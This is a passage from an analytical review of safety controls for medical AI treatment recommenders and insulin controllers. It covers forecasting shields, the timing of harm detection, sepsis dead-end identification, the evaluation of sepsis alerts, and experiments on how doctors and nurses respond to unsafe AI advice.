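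Virtual adults spent 8.8 percent of the time with blood glucose below 70 mg/dL using this controller, compared with 21.8 and 23.1 percent using two other controllers. This is a large reduction, but 8.8 percent is still about two hours a day, and international guidance recommends less than 4 percent for most adults. The study did not include a version without the forecasting check, so it cannot show how much the check contributed.

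Liu and colleagues also trained their controller on adults 1 and 2 and tested it on adult 5. Time in range was 88.9 percent, compared with 89.3 percent for PID, a standard control formula used in commercial pumps, so the new controller had no advantage on this measure. It reduced time below 70 from 10.0 to 3.8 percent. Liu and colleagues compared the 88.9 percent with a PID figure of 75.1 percent, but that figure matches their PID result for adult 1.

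*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller whose forecasts also shape training. The software simulates 30 possible courses of treatment over the next half hour, rejects those it classifies as unsafe and trains the policy to imitate the best of the rest. If it rejects every course, an adjuster based on Zhao and colleagues' formula takes over. The forecasts are therefore partly an internal control under the switch-off test.

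Huang and colleagues give the rejection threshold as 70 mg/dL in one place and as 54, their limit for severe low glucose, in another. They start using the forecasts once the typical error falls below 15 mg/dL. With a threshold of 54, a dose with a forecast low of 60 would pass, even though an error of 15 could put the true value at 45. That threshold leaves no margin above the severe-low limit, while Kwon and colleagues use a margin of 10, which may still be too small for their forecasts. Time in range for virtual adults was 72.5 percent, 2.5 percentage points higher than with the baseline model.

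### What simulated patients leave out

All four studies used only simulated patients. In Kwon and colleagues' simulator, both the policy and the forecaster receive the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Real patients also eat without warning, and the researchers acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the shield's forecasts wrong. A late or skipped meal may be more dangerous, because the forecast would count carbohydrate the patient has not eaten and make an insulin dose look safer than it is.

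Some of the forecaster's accuracy may also come from training in the same simulator where the shield operates. *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) moved closer to practice by training a glucose predictor for each patient on real sensor data. The system recommends both insulin and carbohydrate, and its best policy kept glucose in range 85.5 percent of the time. The policies still learned in an environment built around the predictor, so errors in the predictor could cause errors in the policies.

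According to *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (2026), controllers that choose insulin doses by forecasting their effects are already in wide use, because developers can write dose limits into them explicitly. The pump that Angehrn and colleagues described forecasts glucose by extending a straight line. Before adopting a neural forecaster, a developer would want to know how much it improves on the straight-line forecast in patients whose data were not used to train it.

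## When harm is detected and whether it can still be prevented

A forecasting check can reject an insulin dose before the patient receives it. Other controls reveal a problem only after the drug is in the body or a hospital has treated many patients. People can detect harm from a treatment recommender at five points.

| Point | What people examine | Whom detection can still protect |
|---|---|---|
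| Hazard analysis | Ways the treatment could go wrong | Every patient |
| Testing | Recommendations for past or simulated patients | Every patient |
| The moment of recommendation | One proposed dose and one patient's readings | This patient, before any exposure |
| After the drug enters the body | The patient's response | This patient, if the harm is still reversible |
| Records of many patients | Rates of death and other harm | Future patients only |

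Detecting hazards earlier protects more people, but a hazard analysis covers only the hazards someone thought of, and a test covers only the patients included in it. Later detection can reveal hazards that both missed. Early work can also make later detection faster. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) uses a hazard analysis to design monitors that check a system while it runs.

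### The condition for prevention

Once a patient is receiving a dangerous dose, detection prevents the harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{respond}}<t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

The detection time runs from the start of the dangerous dose until a person or device recognises the problem. The response time runs from then until the correction works in the body, including the wait for someone to act. Together they must be shorter than the time the dose takes to cause irreversible harm.

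In an invented example, an overdose of norepinephrine will cause a stroke after 20 minutes. The monitor measures blood pressure every 5 minutes, a nurse reaches the pump 3 minutes after the alarm, and the drug's effect fades 2 minutes later. The overdose therefore affects the patient for at most 10 minutes, so the patient is safe. If the nurse is busy with someone else and takes 15 minutes to reach the pump, this can rise to 22 minutes, and the alarm may come too late even though the monitor worked correctly.

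Nobody knows the exact deadline for preventing harm to a real patient, and a patient with fragile arteries may have much less time than average. A hospital would therefore need to plan for a deadline shorter than the average.

### Norepinephrine and the four-hour step

The mean half-life of norepinephrine is about 2.4 minutes, according to Pfizer's *LEVOPHED® (norepinephrine bitartrate) injection, for intravenous use*, the prescribing information for one brand. The AI Clinician's decision step is four hours, or 240 minutes, so one step spans

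$$\frac{240}{2.4}=100\ \text{half-lives}$$

Less than a thousandth of a dose remains after ten half-lives, or 24 minutes. By the time the model makes its next recommendation, the patient's blood pressure depends on what the pump delivered in the last few minutes.

Pfizer tells staff to check blood pressure every two minutes until it reaches the desired level and every five minutes after that. At five-minute intervals, staff would check it 48 times in each four-hour decision step. They would normally notice a bad dose long before the model's next recommendation, so that recommendation does not serve as a safety check on the previous one.

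Correcting an overdose abruptly can itself be dangerous, because the drug's effect on blood pressure ends within one to two minutes of stopping the infusion. Staff should lower the rate gradually, which means an overdose takes longer to correct.

Blood pressure monitoring also misses some harms. In a patient with too little fluid in the circulation, norepinephrine can narrow the vessels so much that the kidneys and other organs lose blood flow while the pressure looks normal. Urine output and lactate could reveal this, but usually later than a pressure alarm would sound.

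The deadline for preventing harm depends on the type of harm as well as the drug. If norepinephrine leaks out of the vein, it can kill the surrounding tissue. Staff should inject an antidote as soon as possible, but an injection up to 12 hours after the leak still visibly restores blood flow to the area. A monitoring plan for norepinephrine therefore has to cover some harms with deadlines of minutes and others with deadlines of hours.

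### Testing one-, two-, four- and eight-hour steps

A model with shorter time steps could change its advice sooner. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained policies with four step lengths on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays, 5.9 percent of which ended in death. All the policies chose from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with the fluid limits scaled to the step length. During training, the researchers ruled out treatments that clinicians rarely gave in similar situations.

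The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's estimated value is roughly a survival percentage. The researchers tested every policy on records divided into steps of each of the four lengths, and clinicians scored 94.1.

| Policy's step | Tested on 1-hour records | 2-hour records | 4-hour records | 8-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
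| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang concluded that the one- and two-hour policies had the best and most stable performance overall. The evidence is weak, because 15 of the 16 confidence intervals include the clinicians' score. The pattern also changed when the researchers used a neural network during training, instead of a comparison with similar patients, to estimate what clinicians would do. The eight-hour policy then scored highest on one-hour records, although that estimate rested on very little data.

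Short time steps make a policy harder to evaluate. The evaluation gives most weight to patients whose clinicians treated them as the policy would have. Hourly decisions create more chances for the clinician's choice to differ from the policy's, so fewer patients contribute much to the score. In a test set of about 2,750 patients, the one-hour policy's score was based on the equivalent of 48 patients when evaluated on one-hour records and 341 when evaluated on eight-hour records.

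The tests on longer records also removed the main advantage of a short step. To score a one-hour policy on four-hour records, the researchers repeated its first choice for all four hours, so the policy could not respond to changes after the first hour.

One result favours short steps. The network that summarised each patient's condition, partly by predicting the next set of readings, had a mean squared error of 0.23 with one-hour steps and 0.40 with four-hour steps. This is unsurprising, since with one-hour steps it had to predict less far ahead.

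The study estimated survival and did not measure how soon anyone would detect a harmful dose. It also excluded patients whose records were too short for an eight-hour step, possibly including some of those who deteriorated fastest. Even a one-hour step spans 25 half-lives of norepinephrine, so a model with hourly steps would still rely on staff to detect a harmful dose.

### Why normal glucose can follow an unsafe insulin dose

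With insulin the timing is reversed. Insulin lispro, a fast-acting type, has a half-life of about one hour after injection under the skin, according to the FDA's *HUMALOG (insulin lispro) injection, for subcutaneous or intravenous use*. A controller that decides every five minutes, like those in Kwon and colleagues' simulations, makes 12 decisions in that time and can easily add more insulin before the last dose has taken full effect.

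The amount of lispro in the blood peaks after about an hour, but its effect on glucose peaks later. In healthy volunteers given a 20-unit dose, the effect peaked at a median of 2.4 hours (range 0.5 to 4.7). Merck Manuals' *Onset, Peak, and Duration of Action of Human Insulin Preparations* gives an earlier peak, at 45 to 75 minutes, and a total duration of three to five hours. A monitor that relied on the earlier figure might classify the danger as over while the effect was still growing.

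The following invented example shows the problem for someone who takes enough insulin to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL and then does not eat.

| Hours after the dose | Share of the effect so far | Glucose (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 150 |
| 1 | 20% | 130 |
| 2 | 50% | 100 |
| 3 | 80% | 70 |
| 5 | 100% | 50 |

Glucose stays in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL for three hours, even though the dose was too large from the start. If an alarm went off at 70 mg/dL, glucose would still fall by another 20 mg/dL. Nobody can remove the insulin, so the patient has to eat carbohydrate. According to the FDA document, low glucose can return after an apparent recovery, so a single normal reading after treatment does not mean the danger has passed.

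*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) accounts for this delay by defining an insulin decision as unsafe if it leads to a hazard at any time while that dose can still affect the patient. By that definition, the dose in the example is unsafe at hour zero.

### Safe, warning and catastrophic conditions

The same work on artificial pancreas systems divides a patient's possible conditions into three regions. In the safe region nothing needs to change, and in the hazardous region harm is occurring. Between them is a region where the patient will enter the hazardous region without corrective action, but at least one action can still bring the patient back to safety.

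Engineers who build safety monitors for robots make a similar division. *SMOF* (Masson, 2016) separates safe, warning and catastrophic states. The monitor acts in the warning states, which form a margin around the catastrophic ones. The monitor should also be permissive, meaning it leaves the system enough freedom to do its job.

The prevention condition shows how wide the margin must be. If a reading approaches the danger limit at a speed *v*, the smallest margin that works is

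$$m=v\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{respond}})$$

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure (MAP) is falling by 2 mmHg a minute and serious harm begins at 55 mmHg. If the system checks every 5 minutes and a response takes 3 minutes, MAP can fall by 16 mmHg in that time, so the warning must start at 71. But the usual treatment target in septic shock is about 65, so the alarm would sound for many patients whose pressure is on target, and staff would soon ignore it.

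A sensor in an artery measures blood pressure continuously. If it cuts the detection time to half a minute, the margin shrinks to 7 and the warning can start at 62. In this example, faster measurement makes the alarm usable without any change to the model.

Sometimes no workable margin exists. *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems* uses the example of a robotic walking aid to explain when a margin is possible, and proposes an alternative for when it is not. For a drug, one alternative is to prevent the dangerous dose, for instance with a hard limit in the pump.

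A patient can also be beyond help before any harm is visible. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) calls a state irrecoverable if no action can keep the system out of the unsafe region. For example, a fast car one metre from a curb cannot avoid hitting it. Even an accurate alarm cannot prevent the harm once the system is in such a state.

### Stopping a pump at a low reading or on a forecast

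A simple insulin pump can stop delivery when glucose reaches a fixed threshold, such as 70 mg/dL. A predictive pump stops earlier, when it forecasts low glucose. The pump that Angehrn and colleagues described stops insulin when its straight-line forecast for 30 minutes ahead is below 80 mg/dL. If glucose falls steadily by *v* mg/dL a minute, this pump stops insulin 30 + 10/*v* minutes before glucose reaches 70 mg/dL.

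| Fall per minute (mg/dL) | Glucose when the forecast rule stops insulin | Minutes left before glucose reaches 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 50 |
| 1 | 110 | 40 |
| 2 | 140 | 35 |

A pump that stops insulin when glucose reaches 70 mg/dL has no time left by this measure. A predictive pump stops earlier, but it gains less time than it appears to because insulin already under the skin continues to act. If that insulin declines with a half-life of one hour, 63 percent of it remains after 40 minutes. Both kinds of pump work best against a slow fall in glucose caused by steady background delivery, and neither can undo a large mealtime dose.

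Forecasting causes some unnecessary stops, since glucose that is falling at 110 may level off at 90 even if the pump keeps running. In its trial, the predictive pump reduced low readings without making high ones more common, compared with no automatic suspension. Because this pump also stops at any reading below 70, the trial could not show how much of the benefit came from the forecast and how much from the simple threshold. A direct test would compare a group whose pumps stop only below 70 with a group whose pumps also use the forecast.

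### Medical dead-ends

For insulin, researchers can write down the unsafe region and calculate backwards from it. Nobody can do this for death from sepsis. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021), Fatemi, Killian and colleagues therefore tried to learn from patient records which states are medical dead-ends, meaning states from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

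Their method uses reinforcement learning to decide what to avoid instead of what to give. One neural network learns from a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise. With the best possible treatment at every later step, the value of a treatment is the patient's minimum risk of death with a minus sign in front. That risk has three parts:

$$\text{minimum risk}=p_{\text{dead-end}}+p_{\text{immediate}}+p_{\text{later}}$$

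Here *p*<sub>dead-end</sub> is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, *p*<sub>immediate</sub> is the probability that the patient dies immediately, and *p*<sub>later</sub> is the probability that the patient dies later through bad luck despite the best care. The sum is the lowest risk of death still achievable after this treatment. If this risk is 100 percent for every treatment, the state is a dead-end.

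Fatemi and colleagues proved that a policy meets their definition of security if its probability of choosing any treatment is never above 1 minus that treatment's minimum risk. For example, if a treatment has a minimum death risk of 80 percent, the policy may choose it at most 20 percent of the time. A second network, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, is used to confirm the first network's warnings.

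The researchers applied the method to 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They used four-hour time steps and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. A red flag required the median value across the 25 treatments to be −0.25 or lower in the first network and 0.75 or lower in the second. A yellow flag used the looser thresholds of −0.15 and 0.85.

Taken at face value, a red flag therefore means a risk of death of at least about 25 percent. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds that best separated survivors from non-survivors, and they warned against reading a flag as an exact dead-end.

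In the test group, 32.6 percent of patients who died had a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5 percent of survivors. Because far more patients survived than died, these rates correspond to about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived. A doctor who stopped treatment because of a long-lasting red flag would have been wrong about roughly one in eight of these patients. The researchers said that nobody should use the method on its own to withhold care.

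An earlier warning is more useful for prevention than detecting a true dead-end, where by definition nothing will help. Fatemi and colleagues studied 151 patients with enough data before and after their first red or yellow flag, 77 of whom survived. Before the flag, survivors and non-survivors had similar organ failure scores and estimated values. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, about when clinicians sharply increased fluids and vasopressors.

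Fatemi and colleagues suggested that treatment choices may have helped push some patients into dead-ends, since the networks rated other options as safer. That is possible, but doctors also give more drugs to patients who are getting worse, and the study could not establish whether the treatments contributed to the decline or were given in response to it.

The researchers counted a patient's last recorded point as death even when it came before biological death, for example after staff disconnected life support. Some apparent dead-ends may therefore reflect a decision to stop treatment rather than a patient who could not have been saved. The method also covers only fluids and vasopressors, so a patient whom surgery could save might appear to be in a dead-end.

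### Earlier warnings from a more pessimistic estimate

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) changed the method to give earlier warnings. Its networks estimate the average of a treatment's worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth, instead of the average of all its outcomes. The study used hourly steps and records from 6,188 patients, of whom 836 died.

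The new version raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method. Its C-statistic for distinguishing patients who died from survivors was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the original.

Making a risk estimate more pessimistic does not by itself add information. If a patient has a 4 percent risk of death, counting only the worst tenth of possible outcomes raises the estimate to 40 percent, because all the deaths fall in that tenth. The patient's condition has not changed, and lowering the alarm threshold on the original estimate would have much the same effect. In Killian and colleagues' results, flags came earlier by about as much for survivors as for patients who died, so false alarms also came earlier.

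The higher C-statistic is better evidence of progress because it does not depend on one threshold. Much of that gain probably came from better training. When the researchers kept the original average and only added a penalty against overoptimistic estimates, the C-statistic was already 0.77.

### When the alarm comes after the doctor

An alarm may come early enough to prevent harm and still add nothing if clinicians have already acted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this for a model by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. The model scores each patient's sepsis risk every 20 minutes, and the University of Michigan's hospital raises an alert at a score of six or higher.

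The researchers used 77,582 hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9 percent involved sepsis. For each stay, they took the patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times. The last cut-off was when a clinician first showed suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

| Scores counted | C-statistic | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
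|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The high result in the first row includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis. Most evaluations use the second cut-off, which is still too late for most patients, because in 84.8 percent of sepsis cases a clinician had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. At the third cut-off, flagged patients were no more likely to have sepsis than patients picked at random.

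Kamran and colleagues suspected that Epic's model relied on clinicians' actions, because its inputs include antibiotics. To check, they built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its C-statistic fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the second and third cut-offs, a smaller drop than Epic's. Both models also had less data early in a stay, when the typical patient with sepsis had 22 orders on record, compared with 79 later.

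The third row may slightly understate the score's performance. A patient's highest score tends to rise with the length of observation. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, while other patients stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the other patients had more time to reach a high score by chance, that would help explain a C-statistic below 0.5. A fairer comparison would use equally long periods for both groups.

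A doctor may order a lactate test without having recognised sepsis, so an alert after the order could still speed up antibiotics. However, Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found that patients did not get antibiotics faster with the Epic model. Their own results cover the version used at one hospital from 2018 to 2020, and a later version would need the same evaluation.

A hospital could test any external control on a vasopressor recommender by measuring how often the control flags a dose before a nurse or doctor has changed it.

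### How long a small rise in deaths stays hidden

Some harm is invisible in any single patient. When someone with septic shock dies, nobody can tell whether a slightly different dose would have saved them, so the harm appears only as a higher death rate. To compare the death rates before and after a hospital adopts a recommender, the number of patients needed in each period is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

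Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two death rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The table starts from the 5.9 percent death rate in Sun and Tang's records and assumes a hospital that treats 500 such patients a year.

| Death rate with the recommender | Patients needed in each period | Years of use before detection | Extra deaths by then |
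|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 36,200 | 72 | 181 |
| 6.9% | 9,400 | 19 | 94 |
| 7.9% | 2,500 | 5 | 50 |
| 8.9% | 1,190 | 2.4 | 36 |

A single hospital would need 19 years to detect a rise of one percentage point in mortality, and even then it would have a one-in-five chance of missing it. Twenty hospitals that pooled their data could detect it in about 11 months, but the number of additional deaths before detection would be the same, at 94.

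These figures are optimistic in some ways. They assume that nothing else changes the death rate for years, and they leave out the three extra months that a hospital counting deaths within 90 days has to wait for the last patients' results. Checking the data every month would find a large rise sooner, but each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm, so the hospital would need a stricter threshold.

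Hospitals can learn much faster from events that are more common than deaths and more closely tied to the model. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the retrained sepsis model recommended a sudden dose change for 8 percent of patients, compared with 3 percent for clinicians. By the same formula, a hospital needs about 320 patients in each group to detect that difference, which takes less than eight months at 500 patients a year. It can also count these recommendations while the software runs in the background, before anyone follows its advice.

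## Review by clinicians as an external control

Harm from a recommender can take years to show up in death rates, so most decision-support systems depend on a clinician to reject bad advice before anyone acts on it. This external control works only if clinicians notice the bad advice, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how reliably they do.

### Thirty-eight doctors in a simulated ward

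Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this control on fluid and vasopressor doses, the same treatments that the AI Clinician recommends. They built a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors saw six patients with sepsis and went through the same steps for each one:

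1. The doctor examined the patient, prescribed fluid and vasopressor for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
2. A screen showed the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation.
3. The doctor prescribed again and could again ask for help.
4. The doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

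The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The doctors believed that the AI was real and that its developers had validated it only on past records.

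| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 40 mL an hour | 80 mL an hour |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The 92 percent rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract includes cases in which the doctor would not have stopped the advice but asked for senior help. Festor and colleagues assumed that a senior doctor would most likely have rejected it, which is plausible, but no senior doctor was there to do so. The doctors would not themselves have stopped about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations, and in about six of those cases they did not ask for help either.

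Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for a second opinion 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for more experienced doctors. The two groups stopped unsafe advice at similar rates (79 and 83 percent). Much of the protection that junior doctors provide therefore depends on a senior colleague being free to answer. Festor and colleagues suggested that some tools might be suitable for junior doctors only when those doctors have that support.

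In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then made three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor to change the decision. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to accepting it. Jia and colleagues' safety case treated the nurse as a barrier against a doctor's mistakes, but in these two cases the nurse caused the mistake.

Doctors also refused many safe recommendations. Suppose a recommender gives 1,000 recommendations and 20 are unsafe, which is close to the penalised AI Clinician's rate. At the rates in the simulation, doctors would stop about 17 of the unsafe recommendations and 284 of the safe ones. Refusing a safe recommendation does no harm if the doctor's own dose is as good, but if the model doses better than doctors, these refusals remove much of its benefit. Doctors may also be less alert when one recommendation in 50 is unsafe than they were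 in the simulation, where one in three was.

### How unsafe advice pulls on the dose

Doctors changed at least one dose in 46 percent of cases after seeing the advice. Festor and colleagues measured its influence as the share of the distance that a doctor moved towards the recommended dose:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final dose}-\text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose}-\text{initial dose}}$$

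If a doctor first chooses 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50 and settles on 0.18, the influence is 0.08 / 0.40, or 0.2. The researchers found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed half of the same doctors and reported how far their final doses were from the advice. For vasopressors, the gap was 0.30 after unsafe advice and 0.04 after safe advice. Combining these gaps with the average changes in the table suggests that doctors moved about a fifth of the way towards the recommendation in both cases. This is a rough estimate, because it uses averages from two overlapping groups and assumes that every change was towards the advice. If it is right, doctors gave unsafe advice about as much weight as safe advice, and more extreme recommendations moved the dose further.

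Asking for a second opinion may have limited the harm from unsafe advice. In the scenarios where this advice shifted vasopressor doses most, the shift seemed to disappear when Festor and colleagues excluded doctors who had asked for a second opinion. The doctors most influenced by the advice were therefore often the ones who had asked for one.

### Whether explanations helped

An explanation could help a doctor see why a recommendation is wrong. The screen in the simulation showed four at once:

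- how much better the model rated its recommended dose than the alternatives
- how the model expected the dose to change the patient's short-term risk of death
- the five patient measurements that contributed most to the advice
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

Nagendran and colleagues had usable eye-tracking data for 19 of the 38 doctors. These doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe. That difference could be due to chance, but the researchers cautioned that they had too few doctors to rule out a real effect.

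The doctors also rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 overall for usefulness, but their ratings did not correlate with how much they looked at each explanation. A hospital therefore can't learn whether its staff use the explanations by asking whether they find them useful.

The study is weak evidence against explanations. Every doctor saw all four explanations, so the study did not measure how many unsafe doses they would have accepted without any. An extreme overdose may also be obvious to a doctor who has just examined the patient, in which case an explanation adds little. An explanation might matter more when a dose is only slightly wrong.

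### Physicians who trusted a label over their own results

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports much more reliance on AI in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician decided whether to give an invented drug to each of 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, and then saw whether the patient recovered. A supposed AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. In fact the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

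| | Experiment 1: effective drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Average rating of the drug for "high sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating of the drug for "low sensitivity" patients (0–100) | 51 | 47.2 |
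| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the drug from about ten more patients in the "low sensitivity" group of 30 than in the other group. At the drug's true success rate, that would mean about five fewer recoveries.

In the second experiment, physicians who followed the label also saw less of the evidence against it. The average physician treated about 23 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, leaving only seven untreated patients from whom to learn that people recovered just as often without the drug. The label cannot explain the whole mistake, because physicians also gave the useless drug a rating of 47 for patients the AI had labelled poor candidates. People often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

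Vinas and colleagues acknowledged that the physicians may have behaved sensibly. Medical training teaches doctors to follow tested protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody had told these physicians whether the AI was validated or experimental. This is a good defence of their first few prescriptions, but a less convincing one of the ratings they gave after seeing 60 results.

### Nurses and a misleading red bar

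Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive-care cases each and rate their concern about each patient from 0 to 10 (Ohio State University, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). The participants had either no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes highlighting relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

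AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants were 53 to 67 percent better at telling emergencies from other cases with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading.

Performance can fall by more than 100 percent because it is measured as the difference in concern between the two kinds of patient. Suppose participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergencies and 4 for other patients, a gap of 3 points. A fall of 100 percent would close the gap, and a fall of 120 percent would mean that participants worry slightly more about the patients who are not in danger.

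Participants had found many of these cases easy without AI, so the prediction overrode a judgement they could have made alone. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The highlighted data made little difference, even when it did not support the prediction.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | Simulated ward | Invented drug | Patient monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
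| Participants | Intensive-care doctors | Physicians from many specialties | Mostly nursing students |
| Own judgement before the AI's | Yes | No | No |
| Task | Familiar | Invented disease and drug | Past intensive-care cases |
| Type of error | Extreme dose | Meaningless label | Wrong prediction |
| Could one case reveal the error? | Usually | No | Often |

Expertise is an obvious explanation, since intensive-care doctors know what a dangerous vasopressor dose looks like and many nursing students are still learning to recognise an emergency. The Ohio State researchers adjusted for clinical experience and wrote that experience does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistake. But their study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it provided little evidence about experts.

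The type of error probably matters more. A doctor can reject an extreme dose by looking at one patient, but doctors in the invented-drug experiments could discover the mistake only by comparing recovery rates across dozens of patients. A real recommender could make both kinds of error. Many doctors would stop a dose ten times too high, but their review would offer little protection if the model recommended slightly too much vasopressor for everyone.

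The settings also differed in how much seemed to be at stake. *Do as AI say* (2021), an earlier experiment on how physicians respond to advice, warns that a web-based test poorly captures the risk of a decision. People may think harder in a simulation with a mannequin than when answering a questionnaire. But the simulated ward had no time pressure or competing patients, so its doctors may have been more careful than they would be on a busy night.

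The two studies disagree partly because the researchers measured different outcomes. Festor and colleagues' main result concerns whether a doctor would stop a dose, while the Ohio State result concerns how far a rating moved. Vasopressor doses in the simulated ward also changed after unsafe advice, so the studies conflict less than their main results appear to.

### Recording a dose before seeing the model's

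In the simulated ward, every doctor prescribed before seeing the AI's recommendation, the order that Jia and colleagues had proposed for detecting automation bias. A hospital could use it in daily practice as follows:

1. The doctor examines the patient and enters a dose, for example 0.10.
2. The software then shows the model's dose.
3. If the two doses are close, the doctor confirms one of them.
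4. If they are far apart, as with a recommendation of 0.786, the software asks for a reason or a second clinician before anyone gives the higher dose.

Doctors who record their own assessment before seeing the system's recommendation have a view to compare with it. The hospital also gets a record of every disagreement, which it can use to check whether the model or the doctor is right more often. *Nothing works without the doctor* reports interviews in which many physicians preferred to finish their own assessment and then use the recommendation to question it, although others used the recommendation as a starting point.

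The simulated ward study doesn't show how much it helps to have doctors choose a dose before seeing the advice, because it had no comparison group that saw the advice first. Doctors in the study accepted about one in six unsafe recommendations even after choosing their own dose. Choosing first might also make doctors too attached to their own dose, which could help explain why they refused 29 percent of safe recommendations. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning doctors to prescribe before or after seeing the same recommendations, then comparing how often each group accepted unsafe advice and refused safe advice.

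Doctors in a hurry might enter any plausible number just to see the model's answer. A hospital could check for this by looking for doctors whose first doses hardly vary between patients.

### The accountability dilemma

Habli and colleagues argued that giving the final decision to a clinician creates a dilemma. If clinicians take the time to form their own opinion, the system adds little value. If they accept its advice without doing so, they no longer provide an independent check and are harder to hold responsible for the result.

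Habli and colleagues were discussing moral responsibility, not legal liability. Their argument rests on two conditions that many philosophers accept. To be responsible for an action, a person needs enough control over it and enough understanding of it and its likely consequences. A doctor who approves a dose controls that final choice, but cannot direct how the model reaches its recommendation and may not understand the reasons for that dose.

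They did not measure how long a review takes, but the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking study needed an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. In a unit with 12 patients and a recommendation every four hours, reviews at that pace would take about six and a half hours of a doctor's time each day. With hourly recommendations, as in the simulation, they would take 26 hours. Real reviews would be faster, because doctors would already know their patients and would not have to answer a researcher's questions. Still, doctors probably could not review hourly recommendations with the same care.

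One reply is that a system like the AI Clinician was meant mainly to help doctors choose better doses, not to save time. Doctors in intensive care already choose doses, so forming an independent opinion adds little work, and the advice is valuable whenever it improves a decision. Doctors in the simulated ward often changed their doses after seeing the advice, even though they had already formed their own view. The advice was therefore not redundant, though the study could not show whether the changes would have helped patients.

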